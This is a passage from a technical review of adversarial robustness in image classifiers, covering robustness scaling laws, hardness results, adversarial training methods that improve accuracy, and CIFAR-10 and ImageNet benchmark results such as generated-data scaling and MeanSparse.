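Robustness may also require a larger model. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change with its input. They prove that a model with p parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p) if it fits n noisy training examples of dimension d more closely than the noise level. This expression leaves out factors for noise and closeness of fit.

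The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional spheres and Gaussian data, among others, have this property. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

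CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd = 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million. A model with 50,000 parameters could fit the labels, but the bound on its Lipschitz constant would be about 55. The bound falls to about 3 with 15.4 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million.

These figures are not reliable forecasts, because images may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. With an effective dimension of 20, nd would be only 1 million. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data "highly speculative". In experiments on handwritten digits by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million, while the law suggests that robustness requires 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that it requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many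 as the robust networks of 2021 had.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that training will find a smooth model. The requirement disappears if training stops before the model fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues as support. It also does not hold for all data. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for such data that grows as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000^(1/3,072) ≈ 1.004, so the bound barely constrains the model.

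The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for classifiers, because multiplying a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any labels. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They proved that, under isoperimetry, a classifier whose training error is below the lowest error rate possible on new data has a class stability of at most about √(p/(nd)), so it again needs on the order of nd parameters to be stable. This proof covers finite sets of classifiers, and they extended the law to infinite sets with a related measure based on the network's scores.

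In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that both stability and test accuracy rose with network width. When stability is low, most inputs lie near a decision boundary, so robust accuracy against larger perturbations cannot be high. High stability still does not ensure robustness, because a few inputs very far from the boundary can raise the average distance.

### Computing time

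A training set can contain enough information to identify a robust classifier that no practical algorithm can find. Bubeck and colleagues constructed such a task. The inputs look like Gaussian noise except in a few hidden directions, in which the two classes are well separated. A simple linear classifier can solve the task, but not robustly. Learning a robust classifier requires finding the hidden directions, which is hard because the data in those directions match Gaussian noise in many statistics, including mean and variance.

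Their proof covers algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks. The number of queries such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with d. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture, but it does not cover methods that look at individual examples, such as nearest neighbor. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later proved that another constructed task is hard even for methods that look at individual examples, under a standard cryptographic assumption. These results show that computation can be the obstacle, but neither task resembles image classification, so they do not establish that it is an obstacle for photographs.

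Two lower bounds for a more natural problem rest on unproven hypotheses. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies how long it takes to find a nearly optimal robust linear classifier when even the best one makes errors. For ℓ∞ attacks of size γ, it gives an algorithm that takes about d^(1/γ²) time and proves that no algorithm can be much faster if the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) had proved a similar bound for ℓ2 distance under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

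OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The gap version, which holds that even approximating 3-SAT takes exponential time, is also false, because a faster exact algorithm also solves the approximate problem. Both hardness proofs still correctly show what would follow from the hypotheses, but they no longer establish either lower bound, or the conclusion of Diakonikolas and colleagues that ℓ∞ attacks make the problem harder than ℓ2 attacks. Finding these classifiers may still be hard, and the algorithms still work. The results of Bubeck and colleagues do not depend on either hypothesis.

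### The size of the regions that networks accept

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric reason why networks are so easy to attack. For each class, they study the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They sample this set by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the image until the probability passes that threshold.

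The paper measures the dimension of the set with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Two equal variances give a dimension of 2, while variances of 100 and 1 give about 1.02, because the smaller variance adds little. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Another method, based on distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's main illustration compares the network's 3,060 from the first method with the photographs' 20 from the second.

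If a set extends in almost every direction, most images should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues derived a formula for a simplified case, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a root-mean-square radius R in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image is

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term covers the directions in which it has some width but may not reach far enough. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060. In the simulation, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose.

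The usual attacker cannot reach even a squared distance of 50, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The simplified model therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not explain why attacks succeed with changes this small. Real attacks also start from photographs rather than noise, and they only need to change the label, not make the network 90% confident.

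Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets that were farther from random noise. Even in the most robust networks, the sets' dimension, measured by participation ratio, was still about 250. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, such as one with a ratio of 80, some samples looked like recognizable animals rather than noise.

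This correlation does not prove that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness through separate mechanisms, and the study did not lower the dimension directly to test whether robustness increased. The 90% threshold may also distort the comparison. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, while undefended ones often exceed 95%, so the threshold selects unusually confident cases for robust networks.

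Another problem with the comparison with photographs is that people would still recognize a cat after small changes to any of the 3,072 values, so the set of images they accept as cats also extends in every direction. A robust classifier must accept those altered images too. Its participation ratio can be low only because small variations contribute little to that measure.

### Changing the definition of robustness

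Some researchers would avoid the conflict by redefining robustness. Under the usual definition, a classifier fails if its answer for an altered input differs from the original input's correct label, even if the altered input has a different correct label. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) describes an alternative that compares the answer with the altered input's correct label. In the alternating strips of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, a perfect classifier has a robust error of 100% under the usual definition and zero under this one.

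Pang and colleagues proposed a robust error of this kind in 2022. It compares a model's class probabilities at each point near an image with the true probabilities there, so a model that matches the true probabilities everywhere is both accurate and robust. This definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness, but the new error is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities for every altered image. The change may also matter less than it seems, since most of the successful attacks that Bartoldson and colleagues examined left the image valid and would still count as model errors.

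Liu also describes a definition that requires only that the classifier's answer stay the same, whether or not it was right. This is easy to check without labels, but a classifier that calls every image a cat satisfies it.

Probabilistic robustness instead drops the worst-case requirement and measures the probability that a classifier is still correct after a random change within the budget. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 weights, random changes would almost never flip the label of an image with a score of 0.5. The classifier's probabilistic robustness on that image is therefore close to 100%, even though a deliberate attack always succeeds. The measure suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but it offers little assurance against someone searching for a weakness.

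*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 222 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness, the easier goal, more than methods designed for it did. Adversarial training also improved worst-case robustness. The specialized methods had higher standard accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

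## When has training on adversarial examples improved ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, but researchers have also used adversarial examples to raise it. They train on these examples as difficult extra data, usually alongside the unaltered data. Standard accuracy rose in several such experiments, by a tenth of a percentage point to several points. Most of these experiments tested robustness weakly or not at all, so it is less clear whether the models also became more robust.

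### Handwritten digits and training without labels

Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early gain on MNIST. When they trained a network with equal weight on the loss for unaltered digits and the loss for FGSM examples, its test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. A larger network overfitted slightly in ordinary training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.78% over five runs when trained with FGSM examples. Adversarial training thus acted as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The larger network also became more robust to FGSM, but that does not imply any robustness to PGD.

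FGSM needs the correct label, because it raises the loss on that label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement by looking for the change that most alters the network's own prediction. In the fuller version of the method, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, minimize

loss on labeled data + α · average over all data of D( q(x), q(x + r) )

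Here q(x) is again the network's list of class probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ, and r is the change to x, with ℓ2 length at most ε, that makes D largest. The second term has the same form as the penalty in TRADES. It needs no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabeled images.

To find r, the method starts from a tiny random change, computes the gradient of D at that point, and rescales the gradient to length ε. It can't start from r = 0 because D is at its minimum there, so the gradient is zero. Taking two or four of these gradient steps instead of one did not reduce the test error.

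| Test error | MNIST | CIFAR-10, all labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.11% | 6.67% | – |
| Random changes | 0.84% | 6.30% | 18.56% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.64% | 5.81% | 14.87% |

Random changes alone gave more than half of the improvement on MNIST and about two-fifths of it on CIFAR-10 with all labels. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making predictions smoother in general, and the rest comes from choosing the worst direction.

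To test robustness, Miyato and colleagues generated virtual adversarial examples from a network trained with their method and from one trained without it. The network trained with their method made far fewer errors on both sets, as long as the images were still recognizable. But these examples came from the same one-step procedure used in training. A many-step attack on the correct label might have found much more damaging changes.

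### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Gains on small images did not carry over easily to ImageNet. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. Training the mid-sized B3 only on attacked images lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. They attributed the loss to a mismatch between clean and attacked images, which causes particular trouble in batch normalization.

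Batch normalization rescales each feature by subtracting its mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has mean 0 on clean images and mean 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In an equal mixture, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a typical clean image, with a value of 0, gets a normalized value of −0.7 instead of 0. The mixed statistics describe neither group well, and the network has to use them on clean images at test time.

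AdvProp, the method that Xie and colleagues proposed, keeps two sets of normalization statistics and shares all other layers:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the network with PGD while it uses the auxiliary statistics.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main statistics and the attacked images with the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the shared parameters.
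4. After training, discard the auxiliary statistics and classify everything with the main ones.

Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp on B7 with ordinary training and with training on a simple mixture of clean and attacked images that shared one set of statistics. Besides ImageNet and ImageNet-C, they tested on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but unusually hard photographs, and Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces an image's textures while keeping its shapes.

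| Test | Ordinary | Simple mixture | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error (lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

On ordinary test images, the simple mixture gave B7 almost all of the gain, so the separate statistics helped it mainly on shifted data. They mattered more in other networks, such as the older ResNet-50, where the simple mixture lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.4. The mismatch was also smaller in larger networks. When Xie and colleagues classified clean images with the auxiliary statistics, B0 lost 3.4 points of accuracy and B7 lost 1.9.

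AdvProp improved generalization to ordinary and shifted data, but Xie and colleagues did not report its accuracy under attack. There is little reason to expect much robustness, because the final network uses the main batch-normalization statistics, which were used only with clean images during training.

The gain also requires much more computation. With a five-step attack, each batch takes about seven forward and backward passes instead of one: five to build the attack, one on the attacked images and one on the clean ones. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 passes through the data, to match the computation used in ordinary training, reduced accuracy to 66.8%, far below the full method's. Part of AdvProp's advantage therefore depends on the extra computation.

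### Adversarial examples that remain plausible images

Attacked images may help most when they resemble images the model will be used on. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface changes something meaningful, such as the slant of a letter, while moving off it produces noise.

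They tested where ordinary adversarial examples lie using an artificial dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, rotated, scaled and shifted by known amounts. Knowing how each image was made let them find the valid image nearest to any attacked one. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved in a direction almost perpendicular to the manifold of valid images.

To attack along the manifold, Stutz and colleagues used a generative model with an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. The attack changes the numbers, within a limit, instead of the pixels until the classifier misclassifies the decoded image. One such change to a handwritten 8 removed its tail.

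An error on one of these images is an ordinary generalization error, because the data source could have produced the image. Training on them therefore adds hard but realistic examples. Training on off-manifold images teaches the network to ignore noise patterns that never occur in ordinary test data, which uses up capacity and examples. On the artificial letters, a network adversarially trained on ordinary attacks needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of a normally trained network.

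On-manifold training clearly raised accuracy on the letters, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on handwritten characters and almost disappeared on pictures of clothing, which the generative model approximated poorly. Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain by training on worst-case rotations, shears and similar transformations, which need no generative model. These helped more than random transformations.

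The success rate of an ordinary 40-step pixel attack hardly changed as test error fell, except under ordinary adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that better generalization need not reduce robustness. Their result is weak evidence that a network can have both, because an undefended network has little robustness to lose at their budget of 0.3. When they trained on both kinds of attack together, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

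The definition used by Stutz and colleagues also requires that the original label remain the most probable one for the altered image. The attack in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues breaks this rule, because an attacked input more probably belongs to the opposite class. Stutz and colleagues therefore doubt that the proof of a trade-off applies to real datasets.

### Small changes to word embeddings

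A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but replacing a word changes a text abruptly. However, a language model first turns each word, or part of a word, into an embedding, a list of numbers that adversarial training can change slightly. Three methods did this with BERT and RoBERTa, two models that learn from large amounts of text before developers fine-tune them for tasks such as classifying sentences.

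*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) adds a random change to the embeddings and strengthens it over several gradient steps. Standard PGD training uses only the final change to update the model. FreeLB also computes the gradient for the model's parameters at each step, which adds almost no computation, and updates the model once with the average. On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, it raised the overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 for the smaller version of BERT and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa.

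SMART, a method by Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead penalizes any difference between the model's predictions for original and changed embeddings, much like virtual adversarial training. A second penalty keeps each update from changing the model's predictions too much. The effects on BERT differed between two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another:

| Accuracy | RTE (2,500 training examples) | MNLI (393,000 training examples) |
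|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| SMART | 71.2% | 85.6% |
| SMART without the adversarial penalty | 70.8% | 84.8% |

When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty, almost all of the improvement on RTE remained, so that large gain is poor evidence for adversarial training in particular. Removing the penalty did eliminate most of the smaller gain on MNLI.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the adversarial penalty to the earlier stage, when the model learns from unlabeled text. Their method, ALUM, trains BERT normally for 500,000 steps, then with the penalty for another 500,000. On SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage, ALUM raised BERT's score from 88.5 to 90.8. An ordinary model trained for about the same amount of time as ALUM scored 89.6, so extra training time explains roughly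 half of the gain.

Only Zhu and colleagues searched hard for harmful embeddings, running 2,000 steps of PGD on each example and recording how much the loss rose. On RTE, the median rise was 0.0005 for the ordinary model and 0.0003 for FreeLB. The smaller rise indicates that the FreeLB model is smoother, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy, because the test used only examples that every model classified correctly and perturbations small enough that a reference model withstood the attack.

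Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can change embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can change only text, because many embeddings match no word. That holds only if the attacker can change embeddings enough to reach those of other words. SMART and ALUM let each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001, far too little to turn one word into another.

Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack cut BERT's accuracy on restaurant and business reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%. Like Jiang and colleagues, however, they measured robustness on fixed datasets such as ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI from 53.7% to 57.1%. This is a real improvement on difficult text, but it does not show how well the model would resist an adaptive attack, because ANLI's examples do not change in response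 to the new model.

Liu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that changes to embeddings help accuracy because they may stay closer to the manifold than changes to pixels. The tiny budget is a simpler explanation, since it smooths the model's predictions without training it to ignore meaningful differences between words.

### Robust models as a starting point for other tasks

A model that loses accuracy on its original task can still be a better starting point for another one. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet and reused them on 12 other image datasets. In the simplest version, they froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on its features:

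| Accuracy on the new task | Standard ImageNet model | Robust ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% |

The advantage shrank when Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.7% with a robust starting point and 97.7% with a standard one, and on several other datasets the two were about equal. The robust models had more chances to do well because the researchers picked the best training budget for each dataset, but they confirmed each choice with fresh training runs.

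Robust training appears to produce features that transfer better to other tasks, even though it lowers accuracy on ImageNet. One architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet after standard training and 56.8% after robust training. After full retraining on CIFAR-10, however, the robust version scored 97.3% and the standard version 96.1%. Among equally robust models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, so the lost accuracy still mattered.

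These comparisons concern standard accuracy on the new task, but *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) also measured robustness after the transfer. Models built on a robust ImageNet network were considerably more accurate on clean images, but less robust, than models adversarially trained from scratch on CIFAR images.

### How the perturbation budget affects the result

A larger training budget can protect against larger changes, but it also makes the attacked images harder to learn. For AdvProp, the best budget depended on the size of the network:

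| ImageNet accuracy | No attacks in training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

At 4/255, the small network was slightly less accurate with AdvProp than with ordinary training. At 6/255, AdvProp still improved the large network's accuracy, to 85.3%, while accuracy with the simple mixture of clean and attacked images fell back to 85.0%. Xie and colleagues note that earlier ImageNet experiments, in which training on attacked images always lowered accuracy, had used weaker networks and a budget of 16/255.

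A small budget does not guarantee a gain. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at 2/255, but they trained only on attacked images, whereas AdvProp also trains on clean ones. Gains can also occur at large budgets. With few labels on CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial training worked best when its altered images were, in the words of Miyato and colleagues, "on the verge of total corruption", though accuracy fell at still larger budgets. The method uses a single gradient step, which may be why such a large budget did not hurt accuracy.

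The right budget also depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Salman and colleagues found that the best ℓ2 budget for ImageNet training was 3 when the new task was CIFAR-10 and 1 when it was CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other datasets. They explain this with a task in which a single pixel determines the label. If that pixel differs between the classes by less than ε, a model that ignores all changes up to ε cannot tell the classes apart. CIFAR images are small, so enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over many and makes the differences between classes larger. When Salman and colleagues first shrank the images of all 12 datasets to CIFAR size and then enlarged them, the budget's effect became much more similar across datasets.

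## Which image defenses have raised both, and by how much?

Training on extra images has produced the largest joint gains in standard and robust accuracy. New training objectives have added less, and some of their reported gains shrink or disappear under a stronger attack or in comparison with a better-trained baseline. Except where noted, robust accuracies below are AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

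### Unlabeled and generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan et al., 2019) added 500,000 unlabeled photographs, used an ordinarily trained classifier to predict their labels, and then trained a robust network on all the images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi et al., 2021) instead added artificial images from generative models trained on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) did the same with a newer diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. Bartoldson et al. then trained a larger network on 300 million different generated images.

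| Extra training images | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| Unlabeled photographs (2019) | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Generated images (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Images from a better generator (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| More images, larger network (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

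The numbers in a network's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design. The first row shows results for ordinary PGD training, which Wang and colleagues ran as a baseline for *Robust Alignment*.

The step from 2021 to 2023 is the most informative because the network stayed the same. Standard accuracy rose by about 4.5 points, to 93.25%, and robust accuracy by about 4.6, to 70.69%. The two teams' training settings were not identical, so the better generator may not account for the whole gain. From 2019 to 2021 the network also grew, and standard accuracy fell by a point.

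### Why more images help both accuracies

In the data model of Schmidt and colleagues, one labeled example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, while a robust linear classifier needs about ε²√d examples. The additional examples do not need labels from people:

1. Build a classifier from the few labeled examples and let it label the new ones. About 99 in 100 of its guesses are right.
2. Multiply each new example by its guessed label and take the average as the new weights. A wrong label subtracts signal instead of adding it, so the average keeps 0.99 − 0.01 = 98% of the signal.
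3. The noise in the average still shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, which leaves an attacker less to exploit.

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this in *Robust Alignment*. In the same data model, a number of unlabeled examples proportional to √d closes the gap between standard and robust error. For CIFAR-10, √d is only about 55, but the experiments used hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of images. So the model explains why unlabeled images help but doesn't predict how many a deep network needs.

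More images also make it harder for a network to memorize its training set. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) attacked the 2023 network with AutoPGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Under this attack, the network correctly classified 94.7% of training images and 73.5% of test images. This 21-point gap is much smaller than the roughly 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues found without extra data, although the networks and attacks differ. The network must still be fitting details of the original 50,000 images that do not carry over to new ones, since the gap remains large.

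Generated images help even though the generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs. It cannot add facts about the world that those photographs lack, but it has its own built-in assumptions about how images vary, so it can supply plausible cases between the real ones that the classifier's training data would otherwise lack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it reached 93.27% standard and 71.7% robust accuracy, slightly better on both than the 2023 network, which was also trained on the real photographs.

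These gains do not mean that robustness itself raises standard accuracy, since an undefended network could train on the extra images too.

### A scaling law for robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Their settings ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

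loss = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^u / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^v

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third does not shrink with either, so it sets a floor. Worse images raise the floor and make each additional image less useful. The fitted floor was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator.

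The formula predicted the results for two generator settings that the researchers had left out of the fit. It worked poorly for the worst generator, so they also tried a more complicated form, which led to similar conclusions.

Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, compared with about 6 · N · D for a language model. The number is larger because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image and every training step here includes a ten-step attack. According to the formula, the best use of 100 times as much computing is to train about 9 times as many parameters on about 11 times as many images.

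By this standard, the 2023 network was too large for its training set. With the same amount of compute, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59% robust accuracy, a gain of 0.9 points, but its standard accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.11% compared with 93.25%. The largest network improved on the 2023 network in both, with standard accuracy up 0.4 points to 93.68% and robust accuracy up 3.0 points to 73.71%.

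The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that humans perform at about that level. Getting close to it would take a network about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude, so small errors in the fitted exponents would greatly change the compute required. The plateau also depends on a floor that no experiment has come near. The estimate assumes WideResNets, the TRADES loss and ten-step attacks throughout. It is good evidence that scaling up this recipe is an impractical way to reach 90%, but much weaker evidence about how much compute a different architecture or training method would need.

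### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Part of the error floor may come from the test rather than the networks, because the benchmark counts "deer" as an error even if the attack has made a horse look like a deer. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 label images to estimate how often this happens among the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network.

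The labelers also rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labelers chose the same wrong label. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

People labeled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. They then labeled the unaltered versions of the same images. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, so the attack caused at least some of their mistakes. If they would also have been right on the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31% under the same assumption.

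Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Most of its errors were therefore on images that people could still recognize.

The three people were team members who knew the study's purpose, and whether an image counted as valid depended on how readily each of them reported high confidence. An independent group might find far more or far fewer than 727 invalid images.

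Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau of 90%. The two numbers measure different things, so the match is less informative than it looks. The attack was aimed at the network, so 90.46% is not how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them. The share of invalid images also depends on which network the attacker targets. The paper cites earlier work which found that people are more easily fooled by images made to fool a robust network. As networks become more robust, a larger share of the successful attacks may therefore be invalid.

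### Blocking small variations after training

Amini and colleagues achieved a higher score by starting with Bartoldson and colleagues' network. They kept its weights and changed the values passing through it. For each channel (one type of feature that the network computes across the image), they measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. Before every activation function, they then inserted a rule that replaces any value within α · σ of the mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. If μ is 2, σ is 1 and α is 0.25, a value of 2.2 becomes 2, while 2.6 stays 2.6.

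The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label but give an attacker room to work. The results fit this for a suitable α:

| Dataset | Standard accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

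All three robust accuracies were the highest in the RobustBench ranking at the time. MeanSparse lowers standard accuracy by about 0.05 points each time, so it does not quite raise both accuracies. On CIFAR-10, both accuracies are still higher than the 2023 network's.

Some of the 1.6-point gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 might come from a weakened test. The output is constant inside the blocked range, so its gradient there is zero, and an attack that follows gradients can't use those features to guide its search. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. This could weaken AutoAttack, because two of its four attacks are versions of AutoPGD, which needs useful gradients.

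They ran two checks on a much smaller network, a ResNet-18. Against Square attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, the method raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive attack, which adds a penalty for changing features in the blocked range and so pushes the attacker toward changes that get through:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | 50-step PGD | Adaptive attack |
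|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 84.59% | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| With MeanSparse, α = 0.20 | 84.32% | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| With MeanSparse, α = 0.35 | 83.51% | 55.50% | 55.26% |

MeanSparse lowered this network's standard accuracy by 0.27 points at α = 0.20 and by 1.08 points at α = 0.35. The adaptive attack removed only a small part of the robustness gain, which suggests that the gain is partly real. But the attack still follows gradients through the blocked features, so the masking may weaken it too. A more direct attack would ignore the blocking rule when computing gradients, or craft images on the original network and try them on the modified one. Amini and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on the ResNet-18, so the record of 75.28% was tested only with AutoAttack.

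### Separating or reconciling the two training goals

Adversarial training often combines a loss on clean images with a loss on attacked ones, and the two can pull the weights in different directions. Three recent methods each handle this conflict differently.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train two copies of a network separately, one on clean images and one on attacked images. A third copy, which becomes the final model, keeps a running average of their weights:

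θ_final ← 0.999 · θ_final + 0.001 · ( γ · θ_attacked + (1 − γ) · θ_clean )

After 75 of the 120 passes through the data, the method starts copying the averaged weights back into both learners at regular intervals. This keeps their weights close enough to average meaningfully. Each learner can also have its own learning rate and other settings, which isn't possible when a single network is trained on a combined loss. The accompanying proof that averaging lowers the error assumes convex losses, but the losses of deep networks aren't convex, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

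On a WideResNet-32-10, Generalist reached 91.03% standard and 52.91% robust accuracy, compared with 87.32% and 46.11% for ordinary adversarial training. A single network trained with equal loss weights on clean and attacked images scored 89.27% and 44.81%, so training for the two goals separately appears to help.

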